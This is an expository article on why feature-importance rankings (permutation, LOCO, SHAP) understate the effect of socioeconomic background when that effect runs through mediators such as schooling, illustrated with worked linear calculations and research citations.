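# Why feature-importance rankings can understate the effect of socioeconomic background

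## Background, mediators and what an importance score measures

A feature-importance ranking orders a predictive model's inputs, or features, by how much the model relies on each. Analysts compute these rankings because a model such as a forest of five hundred decision trees has no short formula that a person could read. Researchers in education, health and labour economics publish them for outcomes like exam results, illness and earnings, and the features often include a person's family background.

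A model that predicts income at age 40 from family background, school grades, highest degree and occupation might rank occupation first, then degree, grades and background. But family background affects grades, grades affect the degree, and the degree affects occupation. Once the model has those three features, background may add very little to its predictions, even if its influence on income is large. A reader could easily mistake the low rank for evidence that family background hardly matters by age 40.

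### How researchers measure background

Socioeconomic background, or "background", means the education, occupation, income and wealth of the family a person grew up in. Parental education is the easiest part to collect. Surveys usually record the highest level that either parent completed, sometimes converted into years of schooling. Researchers code parents' job titles and place them on an occupational status scale. A common choice is the International Socio-Economic Index, which scores each occupation by the typical education and earnings of the people in it. Income is harder to measure because families often decline to report it and a single year can be unusually good or bad. Researchers with access to tax registers average it over several years. Few surveys measure wealth, and many use a list of household possessions as a stand-in.

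Composite indices combine several of these into one number. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has an index of economic, social and cultural status based on parents' education, parents' occupations and home possessions.

All these measures describe the household during childhood, so they come before the degree, the occupation and most of the grades. A survey may ask a 40-year-old about her father's job when she was 14, and she may misremember it, but the question still concerns a time before her degree. This order rules out some causal explanations, since a degree can't change what someone's parents earned ten years earlier, but it doesn't establish that background affected the degree. That is a further assumption, which researchers can write down in a causal diagram.

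### Total, direct and mediated effects

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables the analyst assumes affect which others, and the arrows never form a loop. The simplest useful diagram for this subject has three variables: background S, school attainment M and the adult outcome Y. Arrows run from S to M and from M to Y. A third arrow runs directly from S to Y and represents every route that bypasses schooling, such as help with a deposit on a flat, a job lead from an uncle, or better health in childhood. M is a mediator, a variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome.

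An analyst who draws the diagram without any confounders is also assuming that none matters. A confounder is a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so creates an association between them. The region where a child grows up could be one, if a strong local economy raises both the parents' earnings and, later, the child's.

If someone could raise S for a child, the total effect would be the resulting change in Y, with everything downstream of S free to respond. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the mediators under study. Here, it is the change in Y if S rose while M stayed the same. The mediated, or indirect, effect is the part that passes through those mediators.

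If the relations are linear, each arrow has a single coefficient: a for S to M, b for M to Y, and c for S to Y.

M = aS + noise

Y = cS + bM + noise

Raising S by one unit raises M by a. Each one-unit increase in M raises Y by b, so the route through school adds ab to Y. The direct arrow from S to Y adds c.

total effect = c + ab

With a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, for instance, the total effect is 0.4, of which 0.3 goes through school.

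The direct effect depends on the choice of mediators. If schooling is the only mediator, an uncle's tip about a vacancy counts towards the direct effect. If occupation is also a mediator, the tip counts towards the mediated effect, because it works by changing the person's job. The total effect stays the same. The formula also assumes linearity. If a year of schooling has a larger effect on the outcome for children of well-off parents, the direct effect varies with the level at which M is held fixed, and the total effect no longer divides so simply into direct and mediated parts.

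### Four importance scores

In the formulas below, f is the fitted model, X is the full set of features and Xⱼ is one of them. L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction (often the squared error), and E is an average over people.

**Impurity importance** is calculated from decision trees. A tree divides people into groups by one feature at a time, with each split chosen to make outcomes within the groups more similar. Impurity, written I, is the spread of the outcome within a group; for a numerical outcome, it is the variance.

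gain of a split = I(group) − p₁ · I(first subgroup) − p₂ · I(second subgroup)

impurity importance of j = sum of (share of people reaching the split × gain) over all splits on j, averaged over the trees

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the group that go each way. The score adds up how much the trees reduced the spread of the outcome by splitting on j. It is a by-product of fitting and records how the trees grew. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a case with two identical yes/no features, either of which determines the outcome completely. Some trees in a randomised forest split on one and some on the other, so both get positive importance, although the model needs only one of them. How the importance is divided between them depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

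**Permutation importance** leaves the fitted model alone and spoils one column of the data.

permutation importance of j = E[L(Y, f(X with Xⱼ shuffled))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The permutation importance of feature j is the rise in a model's error when each person gets somebody else's value of j. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this "model reliance" and prefer to divide the error after shuffling by the original error rather than subtract one from the other. A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. For a single model, the ratio and the difference rank features in the same order.

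**Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO)** removes the column and fits the model again.

LOCO of j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

X₋ⱼ stands for all features except j, and f₋ⱼ is the model that the same algorithm produces from them. The score is the rise in error when the algorithm is trained without j. Retraining means the model can use the remaining features to compensate for the missing one, which shuffling does not allow. Because LOCO compares two models, Fisher and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much the algorithm relies on the feature, not how much either model does.

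**Mean absolute marginal Shapley value**, usually called SHAP after the method, starts from one person's prediction. The method reveals that person's features to the model one at a time, in some order. The prediction moves from the average over everybody to its final value, and each feature gets credit for the change when it is revealed. The Shapley value φⱼ is feature j's credit averaged over all possible orders.

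φⱼ = average over orders of [v(A and j) − v(A)]

v(A) = E[f(the person's own values for A, random values for the rest)]

SHAP importance of j = average over people of |φⱼ|

A is the set of features revealed before j. With only S and M in the model, there are two orders, so background's value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when M is already known. "Marginal" means that the random values come from the overall distribution of the unrevealed features, regardless of the revealed features' values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that the original proposal instead conditioned on the revealed features. The two approaches can give different values when features correlate.

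The SHAP ranking orders features by how far they typically move a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to explain single predictions, and the ranking is computed afterwards by averaging across predictions. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that SHAP values depend only on the prediction function, not on the true outcomes. A SHAP ranking can therefore be computed even for a model that predicts badly.

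The choice of importance score can change how features rank. When Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle-rental records, permutation importance and LOCO ranked the features differently.

### Use, information and effect

Someone who asks how important background is may want to know how much the model uses it, how much information it gives about the outcome, or how the outcome would change if background changed. These three questions can have different answers.

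Whether a model uses a feature depends on the fitted function, which can use a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which X₁ is unrelated to Y, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. In the real data this difference is always zero and does no harm. Shuffling X₁ stops the two from cancelling and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so X₁ has a permutation importance of 2 even though it is useless for predicting Y. Training can also produce such a term, as it did in the same paper when a linear model trained on simulated data picked up 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were both independent of the outcome.

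Background may help to predict income on its own, and it may also improve a prediction that already uses the other features. It nearly always does the first, but whether it does the second depends on what the other features are. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can measure both. LOCO measures what a feature adds to the others, provided the model predicts as well as the data allow. Permutation importance measures what a feature contributes on its own only under assumptions about independence between features. Those assumptions cannot plausibly hold for a variable like background, which correlates with nearly everything else in the model.

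A feature's predictive information and its causal effect differ most when the feature acts through other features. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects Y, with some noise at each step. These variables could stand for background, grades, degree and income. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction of Y, yet raising X₁ by one unit still raises Y by one unit, because the change passes down the chain. Similarly, in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a feature also labelled X₃ affected the outcome only through X₄, a slightly noisy copy of it. Permutation importance missed X₃, presumably because the models relied on X₄.

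*A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes as a minimum requirement that a score be zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. A score that meets this requirement must be zero for a cause whose whole effect runs through the other features. This is not a malfunction, and it is sensible behaviour when the aim is to choose which questions to keep in a survey.

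None of the four formulas contains the causal information needed to answer the question about effects. Raskutti and colleagues define a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. They also show that association is enough to establish whether a feature is irrelevant when its values have been assigned at random. Researchers rarely have anything close to random assignment for family background, so they usually have to supply a causal diagram and defend it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that explain single predictions, reports that one misreading in published applied papers is the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

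When an importance score has a causal counterpart, it is a narrow one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) equates a predictor's effect on the fitted function with its direct effect in causal inference, but warns that even then a causal reading of observational data needs care. In the three-variable diagram, this direct effect corresponds to c. The fitted function f does not include the arrow from S to M.

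### The word "distal"

Public health calls causes like socioeconomic background distal, or upstream, and causes next to the outcome proximal. In 2008 the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that the field should drop both words. Ross and Kendler (2023), in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, examine her argument and agree with much of it. Anatomists first used the terms for position in the body (the elbow is proximal, the wrist distal). Other sciences extended them to time, and people later came to assume that a nearer cause is a stronger one. According to Krieger, the words now conflate distance in space or time, level of organisation, and causal strength.

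Her own example, which Frakt reproduces in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, is a cigarette. It carries carcinogens into the lung, and at the same time it is a profitable product that involves advertisers, tobacco farmers and trade agreements. The economic level is not further away or earlier than the chemical one, since both are present in every puff. She would rather speak of levels, pathways and power. Frakt adds that influence can run both ways, as income affects where people live and where they live affects their income. A causal diagram without loops can represent this only if each variable has a date, so that income in one year affects where people live in the next.

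Ross and Kendler, a philosopher of science and a psychiatrist, accept that causal order differs from order in space or time, and that proximal causes are not always more powerful. They would still keep the words "proximal" and "distal", partly because they find "level" even vaguer. Poor access to clean water, for example, is a distal cause of cholera because it determines who is exposed to the bacterium. A diet heavy in processed meat and a risky gene variant are parallel causes of stomach cancer because neither works through the other, even though the gene variant comes earlier in life. A social factor can also be the proximal cause, as when gene variants that parents carry but do not pass on appear to affect a child's schooling through the home the parents create. Ross and Kendler advise stating in each case whether "distal" refers to causal order, time or something else.

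Krieger's complaint about strength applies equally to importance rankings. Anyone who reads a ranking as a list of causes from strongest to weakest repeats the assumption that the factors closest to the outcome matter most.

"Distal" has only a causal meaning here. A distal cause acts early in a causal chain and reaches the outcome mostly through later variables. In the linear diagram with positive coefficients, background is distal when ab is larger than c. Whether it counts as distal therefore depends on which mediators the diagram includes, and without any it has only a direct effect. A distal cause can be strong or weak. Background is distal when c = 0.1 and ab = 0.3, and also when c = 0.01 and ab = 0.03, though its total effect is then ten times smaller.

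## Why a mediated cause scores low: a worked calculation

The diagram has only three variables (background S, school attainment M and adult outcome Y), so a reader can work out the scores by hand. The coefficients are the same as earlier, but S and M now each have mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit is one standard deviation.

M = 0.5S + noise

Y = 0.1S + 0.6M + noise

The noise in each equation is independent of everything that came before it, so there is no confounding. The data also contain no measurement error.

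The total effect of background is again 0.4, and three quarters of it (0.3) goes through school. Raising school attainment by one standard deviation would raise Y by 0.6, so the total effect of background is two thirds that of schooling.

Now suppose an analyst trains a model on S and M, with data on so many people that the model learns the true equation.

f(S, M) = 0.1S + 0.6M

No other function of S and M predicts Y with a smaller squared error, so a bad model cannot explain the results below.

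### Permutation importance

Shuffling replaces each person's background with someone else's, S′. This increases the model's error for each person, which was just the noise in Y before the shuffle.

error after shuffling = Y − f(S′, M) = 0.1(S − S′) + noise

The noise is unrelated to S and S′, so the cross term disappears when the analyst squares this error and averages over people. The result is the old mean squared error plus 0.1² times the average of (S − S′)². That average is 2, because S and S′ are independent draws from a distribution with variance 1.

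permutation importance of S = 2 × 0.1² × 1 = 0.02

permutation importance of M = 2 × 0.6² × 1 = 0.72

Schooling scores 36 times as high as background. The general formula for the score is 2 × coefficient² × variance. The 2 is there because both the true value and the borrowed one vary. Giving everybody the average background instead of a borrowed value would raise the error by only 0.01. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived the formula for normally distributed features that may be correlated, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, proved a version for any linear model fitted by least squares.

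The effect of background on schooling, a = 0.5, appears nowhere in the formula. A second version of the result by Gregorutti and colleagues shows where it went. With the numbers of the example, it reads:

permutation importance of S = 2 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 2 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.02

The 0.4 is the covariance of S with Y, which equals the total effect because there is no confounding and S has variance 1. The formula then subtracts 0.3, which is the mediated effect. For example, if the shuffle changes a woman's recorded background from well-off to poor, she keeps the degree that her well-off family helped her get, so the model's prediction for her changes only by the direct effect.

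Correlation between features still affects importance, but only by changing the coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues work through a case with two features that are equally correlated with the outcome. If each feature's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, its permutation importance is 0.5 when the two features are independent and about 0.14 when they correlate at 0.9. At 0.9, the two carry much the same information, and the best linear model divides it between them.

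### LOCO

The 2016 paper *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* introduced LOCO as a measure that still makes sense when the model is wrong. In this example the model is right, so the calculation is easy. Without S, the analyst has to predict Y from M alone. Schooling gives some information about background, since the best linear guess of S for someone with attainment M is 0.5M, and the refitted model uses this information.

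f₋S(M) = 0.6M + 0.1 × 0.5M = 0.65M

The extra error is 0.1 × (S − 0.5M), where S − 0.5M is the part of background that schooling does not predict. This part has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

LOCO of S = 0.1² × 0.75 = 0.0075

LOCO of M = 0.6² × 0.75 = 0.27

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the general formula for a linear model as the squared coefficient times the variance that remains in the feature once the others are known. With two features, the remaining variance is the same for both, so the ratio is again 1 to 36. With more features, the remaining variance can vary from feature to feature, so the ratio can differ from the one for permutation importance.

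When the analyst drops M instead, the refitted model is 0.4S, which accounts for 0.16 of the variance in Y. The coefficient, 0.4, is the total effect of background. But LOCO uses this model only to score schooling, so the 0.4 does not enter the score for S.

In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) describe permutation importance as a measure of sensitivity and LOCO as a measure of necessity. Du, Roeder and Wasserman show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) that LOCO treats information shared between features as redundant. Almost all the information that background provides about Y is also in schooling.

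### Marginal Shapley values

Take a person with background s and attainment m. The prediction starts from the population average, which is 0.

S revealed first: (0.1s + 0.6 × 0) − 0 = 0.1s

S revealed second: (0.1s + 0.6m) − 0.6m = 0.1s

Both orders give the same answer, so background's Shapley value is 0.1s, and the same steps give 0.6m for schooling. In the first line, the method fixes this person's background as, say, a well-off family, but draws her schooling at random from the whole population, even though children of well-off families tend to get more schooling. Background's score therefore leaves out the effect it has through schooling.

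In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). This rule does not carry over to Shapley values that condition on the revealed features (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

The ranking is based on the average size of these values. If S and M are normally distributed, people are on average 0.80 standard deviations from the mean.

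SHAP importance of S = 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08

SHAP importance of M = 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48

### Why the gap is so wide

| Quantity | Background (S) | Schooling (M) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Coefficient in the model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Mean absolute marginal Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1 to 6 |
| Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0.72 | 1 to 36 |
| LOCO | 0.0075 | 0.27 | 1 to 36 |

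The ratio grows from 1.5 to 6 because the model's coefficient on S leaves out the mediated effect. It grows from 6 to 36 because measuring importance by squared error squares the coefficients. Squaring cannot change the order of two features with the same variance, but it makes the one with the smaller coefficient look negligible. Many publications rescale importance scores to add up to 100 percent. On that scale, background would get 14 percent of the Shapley importance and under 3 percent of the permutation importance from the same model.

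Bladen and colleagues take the square root of both error-based scores, which makes them proportional to the coefficient again. For permutation importance, this gives 0.14 and 0.85, which restores the ratio of 1 to 6. The same works for a published ranking if the loss was squared error. No such transformation recovers the ratio of 1 to 1.5, because the scores don't include the mediated effect.

Background can even have the larger total effect and still come last. Suppose a were 0.9 instead of 0.5, with less noise in M so that its variance stays at 1. The total effect of background would then be 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64, more than schooling's 0.6. The permutation importances would still be 0.02 and 0.72, and the Shapley values would also stay the same. The LOCO of S would fall from 0.0075 to 0.0019, because schooling would now predict background more accurately. *Decorrelated Variable Importance*,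 a 2021 paper, notes that LOCO approaches zero for any feature that correlates strongly enough with the rest. For a cause like background, a stronger effect on schooling therefore raises the total effect and lowers the LOCO score.

### The scores are right about the model

These numbers are all correct. Changing the background field by one standard deviation, while leaving the schooling field alone, would change the prediction by 0.1. An analyst who lost the background column would predict only very slightly worse. Both facts are useful to the person who runs the model.

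Chen and colleagues tested this use on records from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set up to ten of them to the population mean, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values than when they used values that condition on the revealed features. Marginal values are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants a different prediction from the bank's model, because they reflect what the model responds to.

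Chen and colleagues also give an example where such a score has nothing to do with causes. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Body mass index therefore had a marginal Shapley value of zero, regardless of how body mass affects health.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues write in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) that the default attribution tools "often mistake predictive importance for causal responsibility". The score of 0.02 correctly describes f, so the mistake is the reader's if they take it as a measure of causal responsibility.

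### When the direct effect is zero

Now let c = 0, so that background affects the outcome only through school.

Y = 0.6M + noise

The total effect of S is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half as large as schooling's. But the coefficient of S in the model is zero, and so are its permutation importance, its LOCO and its marginal Shapley value for every person.

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), Hans Reichenbach called this pattern "screening off". C screens off A from E if, once C is known, A makes no further difference to the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates it with HIV. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through sex are therefore no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way, but unprotected sex is still a cause of AIDS. In the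 example with c = 0, schooling screens off background in the same way, so people with the same attainment have the same distribution of outcomes whether their families are rich or poor.

Reichenbach had to deal with this case because he wanted to define causes in terms of probabilities. His definition says that a cause raises the probability of its effect and that no event *earlier than or simultaneous with* the cause screens it off. He excluded later events because intermediate steps often screen off a distant cause, which should still count as a cause. Importance scores have no such restriction. A model of adult income takes in background, grades and occupation together, whatever their dates.

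*Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives the general rule that, given its immediate causes, a variable in a causal diagram is independent of everything except its own effects. If a model contains all the immediate causes of Y, and Y affects none of the features, no earlier cause can improve the prediction. Adding a mediator to a regression closes the path through it, and Greenland and Pearl warn that this can remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure.

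Screening off also happens when a feature has no effect on the outcome. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings on a storm, and once a forecaster knows the pressure, the barometer adds no information. If the background example instead had S = 0.5M + noise and Y = 0.6M + noise, M would be a common cause of S and Y, and S would have no effect on Y, but every correlation would be the same as before. A model trained on data from either version gives S a score of zero, even though the total effect of S is 0.3 in the original and 0 in this one. For background, the order of events rules out the second version, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

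A feature can have zero importance without being screened off. Ewald and colleagues construct a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes around their average. The model with the lowest squared error predicts the average, so it does not use this feature, and the feature's permutation importance is zero. If growing up in a wealthy family made children's later incomes more variable without changing their average, importance scores based on squared error would not reflect that effect.

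### What counts as direct depends on the features

The direct effect of 0.1 assumes that schooling is the only mediator. If a survey measures more of the steps between background and the outcome, an analyst can include them as features, and each one reduces background's coefficient.

Suppose the survey also records J, the quality of a person's first job contacts, and D, the help they had with a home deposit. Both have variance 1 and depend on background, but not on schooling or each other.

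J = 0.3S + noise

D = 0.4S + noise

Y = 0.6M + 0.2J + 0.1D + noise

Job contacts now account for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of background's effect on Y, and the deposit accounts for 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Together they make up the old direct effect of 0.1. Background's total effect is unchanged, but the analyst's results depend on which columns are in the model.

| Features in the model | Coefficient on S | Permutation importance of S | Mediated share of S's effect | Total effect of S |
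|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0% | 0.4 |
| S, M | 0.1 | 0.02 | 75% | 0.4 |
| S, M, J | 0.04 | 0.0032 | 90% | 0.4 |
| S, M, J, D | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

Background's score falls from 0.32 to 0, but its total effect stays the same. In the model with three features, job contacts score 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, which is 25 times background's score. Yet raising the quality of someone's contacts by one standard deviation would raise Y by 0.2, half as much as raising their background by one standard deviation would.

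Two studies of the same population could therefore report very different ranks for background only because one asked more questions about adult life. Background will tend to rank lower in the more thorough survey. The exception is a mediator through which background *lowers* the outcome. Adding that mediator to the model raises the coefficient on S, because the negative part no longer offsets the rest.

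### What changes when the model has to learn from data

The calculation so far has used the true equation, but a real model has to estimate it, and its estimates are never exact. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that a linear model can give a positive permutation importance to a feature whose true coefficient is zero, if that feature correlates with the others, and that only more training data, not more test data, removes this error. With c = 0, an outcome variance of 1 and 1,000 people in the training data, the estimated coefficient on S would typically miss zero by about 0.03, giving an average importance of about 0.0004 on new data. That is tiny, but it can be enough to rank background above another feature whose true coefficient is zero.

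Analysts also often use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, to stop a model from fitting noise. Its effect on background depends on the type of penalty. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. If the analyst minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.15 times that sum, the coefficients in the running example (with c = 0.1 again) are 0 for background and 0.5 for schooling. The model therefore ignores background, though it has both a direct and a mediated effect. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients instead. With a weight of 0.25 on that sum, the coefficients are 0.14 for background and 0.39 for schooling. The formula 2 × coefficient² × variance no longer applies, because the penalised model's errors still correlate with the features. A direct calculation gives a permutation importance of 0.057 for background, nearly three times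 its earlier score, and 0.45 for schooling. The ratio is 1 to 8 instead of 1 to 36.

These two analysts have the same data, and neither penalty takes causes into account. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that when correlated features predict about equally well, the lasso's choice between them can be close to random. Chen and colleagues compared the lasso with the elastic net, which combines both penalties, on gene data with an outcome they had simulated from 40 of the 1,000 genes. The elastic net spread the credit more evenly among correlated genes.

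Decision trees treat correlated features differently because they split on one feature at a time. If c = 0 and the features are normally distributed, a first split at the average of schooling (M) reduces the variance of Y by 0.23, while one at the average of background (S) reduces it by 0.06. A tree with both features available will therefore split on schooling. But each split in a random forest can use only a random subset of the features, and when schooling is not in the subset, background is a useful substitute. The forest therefore uses background even though the true equation does not, and background gets some importance under both the impurity and permutation measures. Bladen and colleagues give another reason why forests tend to overrate correlated features. Each tree takes the best single split it can find, and features that share an effect are strong predictors on their own, so they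 are favored in the early splits. The random subsets reduce this tendency but do not remove it. Forests underrate correlated features when the correlation and the coefficients have opposite signs.

Bladen and colleagues also checked their linear formulas against random forests in simulations with 3 to 12 features and up to 2,000 people. The forests' scores broadly followed the formulas, though less closely than linear models' scores did. But all the features had the same true coefficient, so the simulations do not test a case like this one, where one of two correlated features has a coefficient six times the other's.

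### Shuffling creates people who do not exist

Hooker and Mentch identify another problem with permutation importance in flexible models. If an analyst shuffles pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. The training data contained none, so these predictions depend on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate.

Shuffling background has a milder version of this effect. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 4 people in 1,000 have a background more than one standard deviation above average and schooling more than one standard deviation below average. Shuffling raises this to 25 in 1,000.

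To test how correlation between features affects a ranking, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients and trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on it. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the same order, which matched the coefficients. They then set the correlation between the first two features to 0.9. The linear models' ranking did not change, but the forests and networks now ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and frequently above one whose coefficient was 20 percent larger.

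A simpler simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ had no effect but correlated with x₁ at 0.9, so the training data lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into the empty corners, where each tree could only average the outcomes of the training points that its splits happened to group with that corner. Some trees used points with a similar x₁ and others used points with a similar x₂, so the forest's predictions there depended partly on x₂, and x₂ received a positive score. The neural networks failed differently, because their predictions far from the data varied greatly between training runs. A linear model avoids both problems when the true relation is linear, because the plane that fits the data is also correct in the corners.

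Retraining also avoids the empty corners of the data, since LOCO makes predictions only for real people. It can change a feature's rank. On hourly bicycle-rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high in a random forest's built-in permutation importance but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the features are correlated and how much data there is. In the simulations, weak correlations distorted the ranks in small samples, but the distortion disappeared as the sample grew towards 5,000. Strong correlations still distorted the ranks at that size. Background correlates with most of the other features in a typical model of adult outcomes, so extrapolation will more often raise its permutation importance than lower it, and therefore cannot explain why background ranks low.

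## Other things that move a background variable's rank

In the running example, mediation accounts for most of the difference in importance between background and schooling, because the data contain no errors and nothing is missing. Real data have both problems, which can change background's score without changing any causal effect. Some lower the score further, while others raise it, so a cause that acts mainly through schooling can still rank high. The calculations below change one thing at a time in the example. Before any change, permutation importance is 0.02 for background (S) and 0.72 for schooling (M), and the total effect of background is 0.4.

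### Several measures of the same background

Surveys often record the mother's education, the father's education and both parents' occupations, and an analyst may enter them all as features. If a model has three nearly identical measures of S and divides the coefficient of 0.1 equally among them, each gets 0.033.

importance of each measure = 2 × 0.033² = 0.0022

sum of the three = 0.0067

importance when shuffled together = 2 × 0.1² = 0.02

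Because the score squares the coefficient, each of k identical measures gets 1/k² of the original importance, and together they add up to only 1/k of it. Grouped permutation fixes this by giving each person all three values from the same other person. LOCO also needs to drop the measures together. Dropping one barely raises the error because the other two replace it, while dropping all three raises the error by the original 0.0075. Marginal Shapley values are easier to fix, since an analyst can add up the three values for each person before taking the absolute value, which gives 0.08 again.

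Measures that correlate less closely also lose importance as their number grows. Under Gregorutti and colleagues' formula, features that correlate at 0.7 with the outcome and at 0.5 with each other each have an importance of 0.44 if there are two, 0.11 if there are five and 0.03 if there are ten. Random forests trained on simulated data with up to 62 such features followed the formula. In another simulation, the two features most closely related to the outcome ranked below four weaker ones because those two correlated with each other at 0.9. Once the algorithm had eliminated one of the pair, the other rose to first place. Retraining with a single background measure is therefore another quick check.

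Grouping features corrects for duplicates within the group, but the group's score still depends on the features outside it. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports an example from astronomy, a model that classifies objects from sky surveys. Three features describing an object's size had individual importances that summed to 0.0007, but shuffling them together gave 0.0021. In a version of the model without redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has stretched, the same group scored 0.1422. In the running example, grouping brings background back to 0.02, which still leaves out the effect through schooling.

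Background's score therefore depends on which features are grouped with it. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes finding the features that correlate with the one of interest and removing them before computing its permutation importance. If that procedure removed schooling along with the duplicate measures, background would score 0.32, the value for a model with S alone. The analyst has to group features by what they mean, because a second measure of background and a consequence of background can both correlate with it. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests shuffling when groups are nearly uncorrelated and refitting when they are not. Background and schooling correlate, which favours refitting without the whole background group.

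In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) predicted death within 90 days of a planned hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. Neighbourhood measures such as median income, education and the share of uninsured residents were individually weak, but as a group they ranked first, with about eight times the importance of race and more than sex and age combined. However, this compares many features with one or two, and the group also includes a walkability index. The patients' own incomes were unavailable, so the neighbourhood figures may partly stand in for them. The result shows that ranking features one at a time can understate their combined importance to a model, but it doesn't establish that neighbourhoods cause the deaths.

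Some background measures also affect others. Grätz (2022), in *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, points out that parents' education affects their occupations and, for the most part, their wealth. A model that includes all three captures only the direct effect of parental education. If parental occupation then ranks above parental education, the ranking compares a fuller effect of occupation with a partial effect of education. Grätz finds this comparison throughout research on social mobility. Scoring the measures as a group avoids it, but doesn't rank them against each other.

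### A badly measured mediator

People misremember their qualifications, and years of schooling are a weak measure of what someone learned. Suppose the analyst's record of M has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the record's variance comes from true attainment and the rest from random error.

Among people with the same recorded attainment, those from better-off families now tend to have higher true attainment, by 0.18 for each standard deviation of background. The model has no direct measure of this difference, so it uses background to predict it.

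coefficient on S = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.21

permutation importance of S = 2 × 0.21² = 0.087

Background's score has more than quadrupled, and schooling's has fallen from 0.72 to 0.42. The ratio between them is now about 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 36, although no causal effect has changed. Even if background had no direct effect, it would score 0.024, which is more than it scores in the original example with a direct effect of 0.1. A fairly high rank for background is therefore weak evidence that it affects the outcome other than through schooling.

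*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same bias in estimates of direct and mediated effects. In its example, a mediator with a reliability of 0.8, which many fields consider acceptable, makes the estimated mediated effect about 20 percent too small. In the running example, the same reliability would reduce the estimate by 25 percent, because background already predicts part of schooling and the error is large relative to the part that remains.

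Economists regress a person's income on the incomes of a parent and a grandparent, and a positive grandparent coefficient can look like an influence that bypasses the parent. Modalsli and Vosters (2021), in *Spillover bias in multigenerational income regressions*, used Norwegian tax records to test whether measurement error in fathers' income inflates this coefficient. When they improved the measure of fathers' income and kept grandfathers' income as a ten-year average, the grandfather coefficient fell by 30 percent. Their simulations showed that even a 25-year average of income can leave a positive coefficient when the true one is zero.

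Engzell, Mood and Jonsson (2020), in *It's All about the Parents*, found the same pattern in more than 700,000 Swedish lineages: the grandparent coefficient was larger when the data were poorer and the model was simpler. When they included both parents and several aspects of the parents' status, the remaining association with grandparents was trivial. Part of that fall may come from capturing more routes of influence rather than from reducing measurement error, so the Norwegian comparison isolates measurement error better.

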